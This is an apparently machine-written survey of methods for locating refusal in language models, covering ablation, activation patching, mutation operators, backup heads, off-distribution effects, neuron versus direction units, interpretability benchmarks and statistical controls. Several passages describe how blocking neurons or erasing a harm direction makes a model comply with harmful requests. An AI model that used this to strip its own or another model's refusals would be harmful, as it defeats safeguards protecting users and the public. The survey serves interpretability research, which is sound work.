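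In the two-head model, let head 1 be the primary set and let "Sorry" and "Sure" be the only tokens. A gap of 3 gives them probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. Blocking head 2 in the intact model changes nothing, so the second term is 0. After head 1 is removed, blocking head 2 moves the gap by 6, and the first term is about 1.6. Head 2 therefore scores about 1.6 and an idle head scores 0, a difference that ablating single components in the intact model would not reveal.

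Gong and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. That left 141 candidate heads, including the eight documented backups. They measured each ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60. Conditional Co-Ablation gave 0.94, but only 0.76 when they used its first term without the subtraction.

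A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked heads are all backups. The top eight heads included only four of the eight backups, and the top twenty included six. Dividing the first term by the second, instead of subtracting, put all eight in the top twenty.

The ranking also depends on choosing the right primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. When these replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The primary set needn't be complete, however, since using just one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94.

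Researchers had identified the backups by ablating the name movers, so the test could favour the method. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements from the intact model. Conditional Co-Ablation found them with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for single ablation.

They also checked that the backups' response sustains the behaviour. Removing the name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. When they also held the eight backups at their original outputs, so these heads couldn't respond, the preference fell by a further 0.57 logits. This test is useful for any surviving mutant because it blocks the compensation without removing what the backups normally do.

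Ablating the name movers and the backups together lowered the preference by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven single effects (0.67). This eleventh-order mutant still chose the right name on 71% of prompts, so a tester who counted only changed answers would have seen it survive on most prompts.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged 0.12. On a copying task in eight other models, the heads it added to the primary set did more damage than random heads in all eight, but heads chosen by single ablation did even more damage in three. Gong and colleagues did not test refusal, which has no documented list of backups to check against. One could start from a published set of refusal heads, but searching refusal neurons would be much slower because the method needs two altered runs for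 every candidate.

### Did anything switch on?

The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe oppose the signal even before any component is lost, so their response should change gradually with the size of the loss. The word "backup" is misleading here because it suggests a component that does nothing until another one fails.

They tested seven heads in GPT-2 small that they label as backups. Five responded linearly in the direction they predicted, and the other two barely responded. A different head had the strongest response in the circuit, about seven times the next strongest. Wang and colleagues had already classed it as a head that makes the right name less likely. The counterweight account is therefore most convincing for this head, which nobody had called a backup.

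Gong and colleagues' results contain evidence for both sides. Together, the eight backups directly added 0.57 logits to the preference for the right name before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards. They helped a little from the start, so "opposing the signal" describes them poorly as a group. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so about half of the increase came from heads that together had pushed against the right name.

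Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, much as an inhibitor mutation would. The damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. They describe this as graded recruitment, but Ahmad and colleagues would predict steps this even. A single switch would have produced a jump. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could hide switches with different thresholds.

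Both teams found that normalisation has a limited effect. When Gong and colleagues fixed the rescaling factor at its original value, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. In their four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling.

On balance, some heads in this circuit seem to help more after ablation while others oppose less, and the response seems gradual rather than all-or-nothing. Either way, single ablation underestimates the name movers. The dispute matters more for finding the other components, because if they already respond in the intact model, an experimenter may not need to ablate anything first. Gong and colleagues found some support for this when they ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers, which gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. But when they ablated the name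 movers together with the top eight heads from this ranking, the result matched the effect of ablating the real backups less well than it did with the top eight from Conditional Co-Ablation.

### Searching through sets

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, an interaction-aware circuit discovery method that, unlike Conditional Co-Ablation, doesn't need a primary set to start from.

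JuntaLearner gives every component an adjustable preference, which starts at zero. At each step it adds random noise to the preferences and selects the $k$ components with the highest totals. It patches them all at once with their activations from an altered prompt and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. It then uses gradients to raise the preferences of components that seem to make more of the behaviour disappear. The sets shrink as training continues. In Llama-3.1-8B, they go from 142 heads to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7.

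Large sets make the search feasible because each one tests many combinations at once. A set of 142 heads contains 10,011 pairs, about 2% of all the pairs among the model's 1,024 heads. In the two-head model, any set that includes both heads stops the refusal, whatever else it contains. The smaller sets that follow help to separate those two heads from others selected with them. The method never tests most pairs individually, so it can miss some, but the compute it needs depends on the number of training steps, not the number of components.

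A patching experiment can also hold some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the group of backup heads a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). Averaging over experiments that held different later heads fixed reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers. But holding later components fixed also blocks any real effect that passes through them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that fixing all the eligible heads made the final rankings worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and they don't use this option by default.

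The results so far are modest. The method was tested on 15 combinations of model and task, none of which involved refusal. Its default version scored 0.65 for how much damage its top-ranked heads caused, while patching one head at a time scored 0.64. Choosing the best settings for each task raised the method's score to 0.67, but that gives it an advantage. The clearer benefit is speed on a large model. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, the method was slower than ordinary patching.

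### When the whole model breaks

Large joint mutations are hard to interpret, because removing enough components stops any behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still complete names when they ablated any one feed-forward layer other than the first, but not when they ablated all eleven later ones together. This shows that the task needs something in those eleven layers, at least under this kind of ablation, but not which layers matter or whether they do anything specific to names.

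Vaidyanathan and colleagues address specificity with two measures. "Kill" is the damage from patching a set of components, divided by the damage from patching all the candidates. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max(0, \text{kill}_j),$$

where $\text{kill}_j$ is the same measure for the $j$-th of $n$ other tasks. Patching every candidate gives a kill of 1 on all the tasks and therefore a net of 0. A set that removes 60% of the target behaviour and 10% of the others scores 0.5, which is better than one that removes 90% and 70%. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient method matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net was negative in three. An experiment on refusal could use harmless questions and arithmetic as the other tasks.

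An engineer can find out which members of a large set matter by starting from the joint mutant and restoring them one at a time. Suppose the joint mutant has 100 heads blocked, including both heads from the invented model, and it complies but still writes normally. Restoring either of those two heads brings the refusal back, and restoring any of the other 98 does not. This takes 100 runs, whereas testing every pair would take 4,950. The method would fail if refusal needed two of the blocked heads at once, because restoring one would not be enough.

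If a mutant with many blocked components still refuses, the remaining components are enough for refusal on the tested prompts. But this doesn't show that each blocked component was unimportant. Suppose the gap is 2, with one component adding 4 to it and another subtracting 4. Blocking both leaves the gap at 2, so the mutant still refuses, but blocking only the first lowers it to −2, so the mutant complies.

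## How does a mutant differ from a circuit that training produced?

When an engineer blocks a neuron and the mutant complies with a request that the original model refused, the engineer learns that blocking the neuron caused the two complete models to differ on that prompt. A circuit, by contrast, lies inside a single model, and describing it means saying what each part computes and where the result goes. Chu and colleagues attempted such a description with their chain from detection heads to refusal heads.

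The kill shows that the change matters, but not what the neuron computes. We would see the same kill if the neuron detected danger, if it helped with any answer that begins with "I", or if blocking it disrupted a later layer that has nothing to do with harm.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the claims that researchers make about features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. A weak claim is that one can read the feature from the activations. A much stronger one is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through a particular pathway. The strongest is that the explanation predicts the results of interventions that were not used to construct it. A killed mutant shows that behaviour changed but not through which pathway, so it supports only half of the middle claim. Researchers who give a full account of a circuit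 aim to support the strongest claim.

Training adjusted the parts of a circuit together over a huge number of examples, whereas the rest of a mutant was never trained to work with the altered part.

### What mutation testing takes for granted

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions about ordinary programs. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct, so small artificial changes can imitate most real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) defines the coupling effect as the tendency of tests that detect simple faults to detect complex ones too. If both assumptions hold, tests that kill many mutants should also catch many real bugs.

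*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) reports that several extensive studies support the coupling effect, but that the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is inconclusive. Ahmed and colleagues have since described their own results for conventional programs, in which even chains of hand-designed mutations failed to reproduce most real faults. The hypothesis was therefore already in doubt before anyone applied it to neural networks.

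In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) argue that neither carries over easily. They compare training to a style of programming in which people write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. The training data corresponds to the tests and the model to the program, and an algorithm does most of the programmer's job.

The training algorithm follows a strict procedure, so it never makes the slips that mutation operators imitate, such as duplicating a layer or changing an activation function. Panichella and Liem accept that post-training operators fit the idea of mutation testing best, since they alter the program and leave the tests alone, but doubt that some of these operators represent realistic faults. People do make mistakes when they prepare data or write training code, but a biased dataset can affect the whole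 model without containing a single wrong entry.

It is also unclear what "nearly correct" means for a model. A perfect score on the training data usually indicates overfitting, and even a perfect score on new test data doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as people intend. Correctness is even harder to define for refusal, because people disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

The size of a fault is also hard to define, because counting the altered weights or neurons is a poor way to measure it. Training the same model twice on the same data can give very different weights even when neither run has a fault, and removing three neurons from Gemma-7B destroyed its ability to write.

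That also undermines the coupling effect, which depends on a distinction between simple and complex faults. Mutations in a network can also cancel out. If two components push the refusal gap in opposite directions, a prompt may kill the mutant that lacks one of them but not the mutant that lacks both. Software faults can mask each other too, but studies of ordinary code suggest this is uncommon, and no comparable evidence exists for refusal.

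The critique is largely right, but it is a bigger problem for testers than for someone trying to locate refusal, who does not need to imitate a programmer's mistake. Localisation instead requires assuming that the mutant stops refusing because of what the altered part did in the original model, and neither of the two classical assumptions implies this.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Panichella and Liem. The closest paper is *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, which cites their critique and measures how closely mutants resemble real faults.

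### Do mutants resemble real faults?

The study used 86 mistakes that people had made in the data or code of classifiers. For each one, the researchers trained five copies of the corrected network, five of the faulty network and five of each retrained mutant. They made the weight-edited mutants directly from the corrected copies. They then recorded how often each test input exposed a fault or mutant, meaning that the corrected network got the input right and the altered one got it wrong. Let $k_M(t)$ be the share of a mutant's copies that input $t$ exposes, and $k_F(t)$ the same share for the real fault. Then

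$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t \min(k_M(t),\, k_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(k_M(t),\, k_F(t))}.$$

Suppose three inputs expose the fault in 100%, 60% and 0% of copies, and the mutant in 40%, 60% and 20%. The smaller values for each input add up to 1.0 and the larger ones to 1.8, so the similarity is 1.0/1.8, or 0.56. The study also measures coupling, which is the same 1.0 divided by the mutant's total of 1.2, or 0.83. The coupling is high because the inputs that expose the mutant mostly expose the fault as well, even though the mutant is milder.

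Retrained mutants from DeepCrime had the highest median similarity for 64 of the 86 faults and the highest median coupling for 56, counting ties in their favour. Direct weight edits from DeepMutation++ did best on the rest. Among the direct edits, neuron effect block had the strongest coupling, with a median of about 0.50, compared with about 0.60 for the best retraining operators.

This is good evidence that retraining gives more realistic mutants, but the comparison favoured retraining because all 86 faults were mistakes in training data or training code, which DeepCrime also alters. Even so, the median similarity for its operators was only about 0.15 to 0.25. One possible reason is that real faults are often compound. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that faults in public collections can involve several changes, while DeepCrime can change the activation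 function or the loss function but not both at once.

TensorMutation, which Ahmed and colleagues published in November 2026, predicts DeepCrime's weight changes without retraining each mutant. They developed it using 25,252 pairs of original and mutated networks from 71 small classifiers.

They compared the resulting mutants with 12 real faults. They also included a control that keeps the size of each predicted weight change but points it in a random direction:

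| Source of the mutants | Median similarity to the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime, with retraining | 0.130 |
| Random changes as large as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only the difference between TensorMutation and DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. TensorMutation beat the random changes on nine of the ten faults where their scores differed, so the learned direction may well help, but twelve faults are too few to be sure. Two of the twelve were also uninformative because their test sets were poor. One of those test sets had 200 inputs, only two of which were distinct.

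The result for the random changes matters more for localisation. Their median similarity was about two thirds of TensorMutation's and twice that of DeepMutation++. A mutant can therefore fail on many of the same inputs as a real fault even if its weights changed in an unrelated direction, plausibly because any large enough disturbance makes the network fail on the inputs it was least sure about. If so, two mutants that stop refusing the same prompts may not have lost the same mechanism.

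Severity also affects the scores. A mutant that exposes far fewer errors than the real fault can't score well, whichever inputs it fails on. For one fault, DeepCrime's mutants were so mild that their similarity to it could not have exceeded 0.008. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a random control of equal size for any study of this kind, which seems right. But their networks were simple classifiers with at most 0.67 million connections, and nobody seems to have tried the comparison on a language model.

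### Shock or lost function?

A mutation meant to locate refusal has to leave the rest of the model working roughly as it did before, which is hard to guarantee. During training, later layers adapt to the values that earlier layers usually send. If a neuron normally outputs between 4 and 6, blocking it sends later layers a 0 that they never received in training, which puts the model in what researchers call an off-distribution state. The mutant may stop refusing because this 0 disrupts the later layers, not because the neuron's information is missing. Li and Janson drew this distinction for ablation.

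Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching can also produce unfamiliar states. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around the point (5, 5). The points (6, 5) and (5, 6) are on its edge. A patch that takes the first neuron's value from (6, 5) and the second's from (5, 6) gives (6, 6), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes. Blocking a neuron usually moves the state much further from the normal activations. At (5, 6), blocking the first neuron gives (0, 6), which is 5.1 from the centre.

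Miller and colleagues likewise warn that zeroing can take a model far from its usual states, while average or resampled values keep it closer. An unusual state can be harmless, because the unusual part may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues worry about states that activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built with a dormant neuron.

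In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models with up to seven billion weights. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but a patch could activate them. By switching them off again, Liu and Chen could tell which patches had produced the intended answer by the wrong route. On a task about pronouns, the states these patches created tended to be closer to normal, by the usual measures of distance, than the states created by patches that worked properly.

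A better test held later neurons within the range they have in normal runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches in unmodified models depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range, which is mildly reassuring about patching. But the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted effects that worked through ordinary values in unusual combinations, so it could easily miss others like them.

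Liu and Chen did not test refusal, zeroing or weight edits. One could adapt their method to a mutant that complies with harmful requests by holding its later neurons within the ranges they have when the original model complies with harmless requests. If the refusals came back, the mutant's compliance probably depended on abnormal activity. The harmless requests would need to cover topics similar to the harmful ones, or the test would also suppress neurons that normally respond to topics such as explosives.

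Zeroing is a greater concern. Li and Janson's results on GPT-2 small suggested that most of the damage from zeroing was shock. McGrath and colleagues note that zero is typically an unfamiliar value unless training involved randomly dropping layers.

Eswar and colleagues defend their use of zeroing with four arguments. In their experiments on ordinary text, they compared zeroing the rows that a method ranked most important with zeroing an equal number that it ranked least important. They argue that the disruption from losing that many rows affects both mutants, so subtracting one mutant's perplexity from the other's cancels it. Random rankings, as expected, gave a difference near zero or negative. In the refusal experiments, zeroing random rows at the same depths did not install refusal. The edited models also kept much of their ability to write and to answer harmless prompts, so they were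 not simply broken.

The subtraction works only if the shock is the same in both mutants. Zeroing a row that usually outputs 10 changes that output a hundred times as much as zeroing one that usually outputs 0.1, so zeroing equal numbers of rows can give very unequal shocks. A method that favours rows with large outputs could look accurate for this reason alone. Shock also seems unlikely to add a fixed amount to perplexity. With 30% of rows zeroed in Llama-3.1-8B, one method's two mutants had perplexities of about 830 and 8.3 million. Both models are badly damaged, but subtracting 830 from 8.3 million barely changes it.

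The evidence from refusal is more convincing, at least for hate and crime, because broken models don't usually refuse harmful requests but answer matched harmless ones. It would be stronger with a control that matched the size of the change as well as the number of rows.

Researchers have also tried to avoid shock by retraining the network after each removal so that the rest of it can adapt. But a retrained model might learn to refuse in some other way, which would show that a model can refuse without the component, not that the original model did.

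### Neurons and directions

Even if a mutation causes no shock, it can mislead by altering the wrong kind of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts either 234 components or 239,616 feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-2B. Both kinds of unit may be unsuitable for studying refusal, which can depend on a direction that many neurons share. None of Ma and colleagues' operators alters a direction.

An invented model with two neurons shows how this can go wrong. Let $x$ be 1 if a prompt is harmful and 0 if not, and let $y$ be 1 if it is in French and 0 if it is in English. The neurons mix the two facts:

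$$n_1 = 0.8x - 0.6y, \qquad n_2 = 0.6x + 0.8y.$$

This is a rotation, by about 37 degrees, of a simpler model with one neuron for harm and one for French. Later layers can undo it, since $0.8n_1 + 0.6n_2$ always equals $x$. The refusal gap uses exactly that mix:

$$F = -3 + 6\,(0.8n_1 + 0.6n_2).$$

The table shows the gap before and after each alteration:

| Prompt | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Original gap | Neuron 1 blocked | Neuron 2 blocked | Harm direction erased |
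|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.84 | 0.84 | −3 |
| Harmful, French | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.04 | −2.04 | −3 |
| Harmless, English | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Harmless, French | −0.6 | 0.8 | −3 | −0.12 | −5.88 | −3 |

In the original model, the gap doesn't depend on language. Erasing the harm direction stops refusals in both English and French and leaves the information about French intact. But blocking neuron 1 stops the model from refusing in English, and blocking neuron 2 stops it from refusing in French, so a tester would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model has a separate refusal neuron for each language.

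Patching with matched prompts avoids this mistake. In either language, inserting the harmless value lowers the gap by 3.84 for neuron 1 and 2.16 for neuron 2, which add up to the full difference of 6. The neurons' contrasts, 0.8 and 0.6, also give the harm direction. Patching neuron 1 flips both refusals, but patching neuron 2 flips neither, so neuron 2 would seem irrelevant to an experimenter who counted only changed answers, even though it accounts for more than a third of the effect.

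Patching single neurons can fail in other ways. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that returns "true" only when both its inputs are true. The activations of its two neurons are rotated by 20 degrees. If the first neuron represented the first input, copying its value from a run with two true inputs into a run where only the second input is true would make the output true, but the output stays false. When the researchers rotated the activations back before swapping them, the network behaved exactly as expected.

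Rotation alone doesn't lose any information or make the directions overlap. Directions must overlap when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, with a value of 1, projecting the activations onto its direction gives 1. Erasing the first feature's direction lowers that reading to 0.75, even though the first feature was absent. Erasing the right direction for refusal could therefore also damage something else.

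Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to look for better units. They learn a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. Barez and colleagues report that many features researchers have discovered are easier to interpret than single neurons, and that some influence behaviour. But people should be cautious, because Shi and colleagues cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

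Neurons may also be a better unit than the rotation example suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neuron circuits performed as well as equally sparse circuits of autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse neuron computation from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than most in the refusal studies.

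The evidence on refusal is mixed. Results for the fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B suggest that the neuron is a workable unit for the opening words of a refusal, but zeroing those neurons rarely made the model help. The decision to help may depend on a direction to which many more neurons contribute, although self-repair could also explain this.

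## How can a localisation be checked, and what does it cost?

Researchers can test a localisation method on a network whose circuit they built themselves, because they already know which neurons it should pick out. When a method picks out fifty neurons as the source of refusals in a network whose circuit is unknown, there is no known answer to check against.

### Networks with a known answer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. The compiler builds a graph of the program's steps and works out which values each step can produce. It turns steps that act on single tokens into feed-forward layers, and steps that move information between tokens into attention heads. It then arranges these parts in layers, gives each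 step its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weights.

One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "xacx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, the first feed-forward layer marks every x with a 1, and the second attention layer averages the marks. The first attention layer and the second feed-forward layer do nothing, so a method that ranks either of them above a working layer is wrong. No experiment on refusal can show a method's error this clearly.

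However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that it has no superposition, so a method that works on compiled networks might fail on an ordinary one. To build *InterpBench*, they trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of which came from compiled programs.

To train one, they assign each step of the program to a component. They patch the step and its component with values from another input, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. On its own, this lets the network hide part of the computation in unassigned components. They therefore patch those as well, and penalise any change in the output:

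$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b;\, u \leftarrow u(s))\big).$$

Here $y_b$ is the right answer for input $b$, and $u$ is an unassigned component that receives its value from input $s$. Training of the 16 main models continued until both checks held on every validation example.

Under this second penalty, a mutation operator can flag a component that the answer key lists as irrelevant, because the key defines relevance by patching. Suppose an unassigned component adds 2 to the output on every input. Patching replaces a 2 with a 2, which changes nothing, so the component incurs no penalty. Blocking the component removes the 2 and may change the answer, in which case the neuron effect block operator would flag it.

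Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the compiled network that counts x's. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which don't vary between inputs. Patching that connection has no effect, but zeroing it destroys information the network needs. Earlier researchers had graded three patching-based methods against an answer key suited to zeroing, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when graded against a key suited to patching. So even in a handwritten network, the correct answer depends on the kind of ablation.

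### Scores for ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) presented in *MIB*, mostly tests methods on ordinary language models with unknown circuits. Its tasks are completing names, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It scores a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

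where $m$ is the difference between the logits of two competing answers. $N$ is the whole model, and $m(C)$ is the difference that remains after patching everything outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt. For $m(\varnothing)$, the patch covers the entire model.

Larger circuits usually score higher, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It summarises the results with two scores: CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD, the area between the curve and 1, for which 0 is best. If faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to half the model, and then stays at 1, CPR is 0.75 and CMD is 0.25. If faithfulness is 1.2 at every size, CPR is 1.2 and CMD is 0.2. Leaving out components that work against the behaviour can push faithfulness above 1, which improves a method's CPR but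 worsens its CMD. CMD seems better for explaining refusal, since an explanation should include the components that oppose refusal.

This table gives some of the results. The first column of numbers is for a single network with a known circuit. It shows the AUC, which is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The other columns show CMD.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
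|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate, values from an altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gradient estimate, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gradient estimate, optimal values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Gradient averaged over several activation steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
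| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Exact patching did worse in three of the four columns than the gradient methods that are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow, and they note that it tests each connection alone. Its AUC of 0.28 is worse than chance, but that figure comes from one network, which is not much evidence.

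Values from an altered prompt gave the best circuits on the ordinary models, partly because the benchmark also uses such values to score the circuits. On the known circuit, mean and optimal values did slightly better. The last row is unfavourable for mutation operators, since most of them alter whole components. A circuit built from whole components has to include all of their outgoing connections, so it is large for what it explains.

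Faithfulness scores also depend on details that look minor. The circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small originally scored 87%. Miller and colleagues obtained scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit by changing the kind of ablation, the tokens it covered, or whether it cut components or connections. The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 2 on both. Dividing the average logit differences gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt (50% and 200%) gives 125%.

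Researchers have since tried newer methods on more of the known circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on some models' known circuits and used it to predict those of other models. Its median AUC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946. A second method, fitted to each model separately without using the known circuits, reached 0.950. Both were competitive with older methods that Tan and colleagues reran on the same cases. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.81 in the table, which comes from a different network.

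### Why refusal has no answer key

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Refusal is an especially hard case because nobody can write it down as a program. A network compiled to output "Sorry" whenever a prompt contains a word from a list would only be a keyword filter, and it could refuse a question about killing a Python process, which a good model should answer.

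The existing test networks also lack the features that make refusal hard to locate. InterpBench's models each perform one task, so they can't be used to test whether a method confuses refusal with the ability to write. Their training also discourages self-repair, in which other components compensate for a changed one. During training, Gupta and colleagues patch a component assigned to part of a program and penalise the network if its output doesn't change as the program's would. A method could therefore score perfectly on these networks and still miss every backup component in a chatbot.

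Faithfulness can't replace an answer key either. A high score for a refusal circuit would mean that it could reproduce the refusal gap on the tested prompts under one kind of ablation, but a different circuit might score just as well.

### What a control has to rule out

Without an answer key, researchers have to rule out other explanations for an effect. One is a faulty edit, such as zeroing a head after the layer has already mixed the heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found this error in existing code it was auditing, and showed that in GPT-2 small the resulting scores were almost unrelated to the correct ones. In a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. Researchers can catch this mistake by checking, before the experiment, that the edit zeroes only the chosen head's part of the input to the output weights.

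The score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the study's copying examples right. If the probability of the right word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the word still ranks first and accuracy stays the same, but its log-probability falls by 0.41. The model got 0.0% on arithmetic, so accuracy could not fall there. Refusal counts have the same two problems. A model that firmly refuses all 100 prompts can lose much of its refusal gap before any answer changes, and if a model already complies with nearly every prompt, its refusal count has little room to fall.

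A third explanation is that any heads would have done. The study chose five heads using 100 copying examples and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is

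$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

None of the 1,000 control sets did as well, so $p$ is 1/1,001. With ten control sets, $p$ can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09. With three, as in the experiment that installed refusal by zeroing rows, it can't go below 0.25. The 1,000 sets needed no extra runs because the study averaged effects it had already measured for single heads, so they don't show the effect of ablating five heads together.

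These heads have passed every test so far, but they may not be specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 and $p$ rose to 0.27. A study of refusal that compared its neurons only with random ones could likewise misreport general-purpose neurons as refusal neurons.

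### The same size in a random direction

Random components may also have smaller outputs than the chosen ones, so ablating them may change the network less. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, avoid this problem by applying the control to the same component. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer. Mean ablation of a block adds a vector to the residual stream, equal to the block's average output minus its current output. Their control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled. If the vector is (3, 0, −4), the control might add (−4, 3, 0), which also has length 5 but points in a different direction.

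The smallest MambaVision model seems to be fragile at one attention block, whatever that block computes. Ablating the block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, which made it look like the most important one, but the shuffled control lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. The test can detect when a block's content matters. In a model that uses only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control.

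Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered the result by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 when the blocks' changes were shuffled but kept aligned with one another. So the blocks' content did matter, but ablating one block at a time had hidden its effect. One shuffle isn't enough for such a comparison. For one block in another model, the estimated effect of content fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

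Kousar and Zia used these size-matched controls only on image classifiers, but the idea carries over easily to a neuron in a language model. Blocking a neuron with activation $a$ and outgoing weights $w$ adds $-a\,w$ to the stream. To add the shuffled version instead, one would change the outgoing weights from $w$ to

$$w - \Pi w,$$

where $\Pi$ shuffles the entries. This control is itself a mutation operator, and it matches the size of the block at every token, as long as the neuron's activation stays the same. If blocking lowers the refusal gap by 2 and the shuffled versions lower it by 0.1 on average, the neuron's direction matters. If they lower it by 1.8, almost any disturbance of that size would have done the same. But a neuron that is equally active on harmless prompts could also pass this test, so it doesn't replace a comparison with harmless prompts.

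### Thirty-five million runs

Mutating each of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 feed-forward neurons separately, and running every mutant on 100 prompts, takes 35,020,800 forward passes for one operator. A random operator such as Gaussian fuzzing needs repeats, and five draws per neuron bring the total to 175,104,000. This table compares methods on 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts:

| Method | Approximate computation |
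|---|---|
| Direct contributions only | 200 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | 200 forward and 100 backward passes |
| Gradient averaged over 5 steps in each of 36 layers | 18,000 forward passes, plus backward passes |
| Blocking every neuron, harmful prompts only | 35 million forward passes |
| Blocking every neuron, both prompts | 70 million forward passes |
| Exact patching, both directions | 70 million forward passes |
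| Fuzzing, five draws, both prompts | 350 million forward passes |

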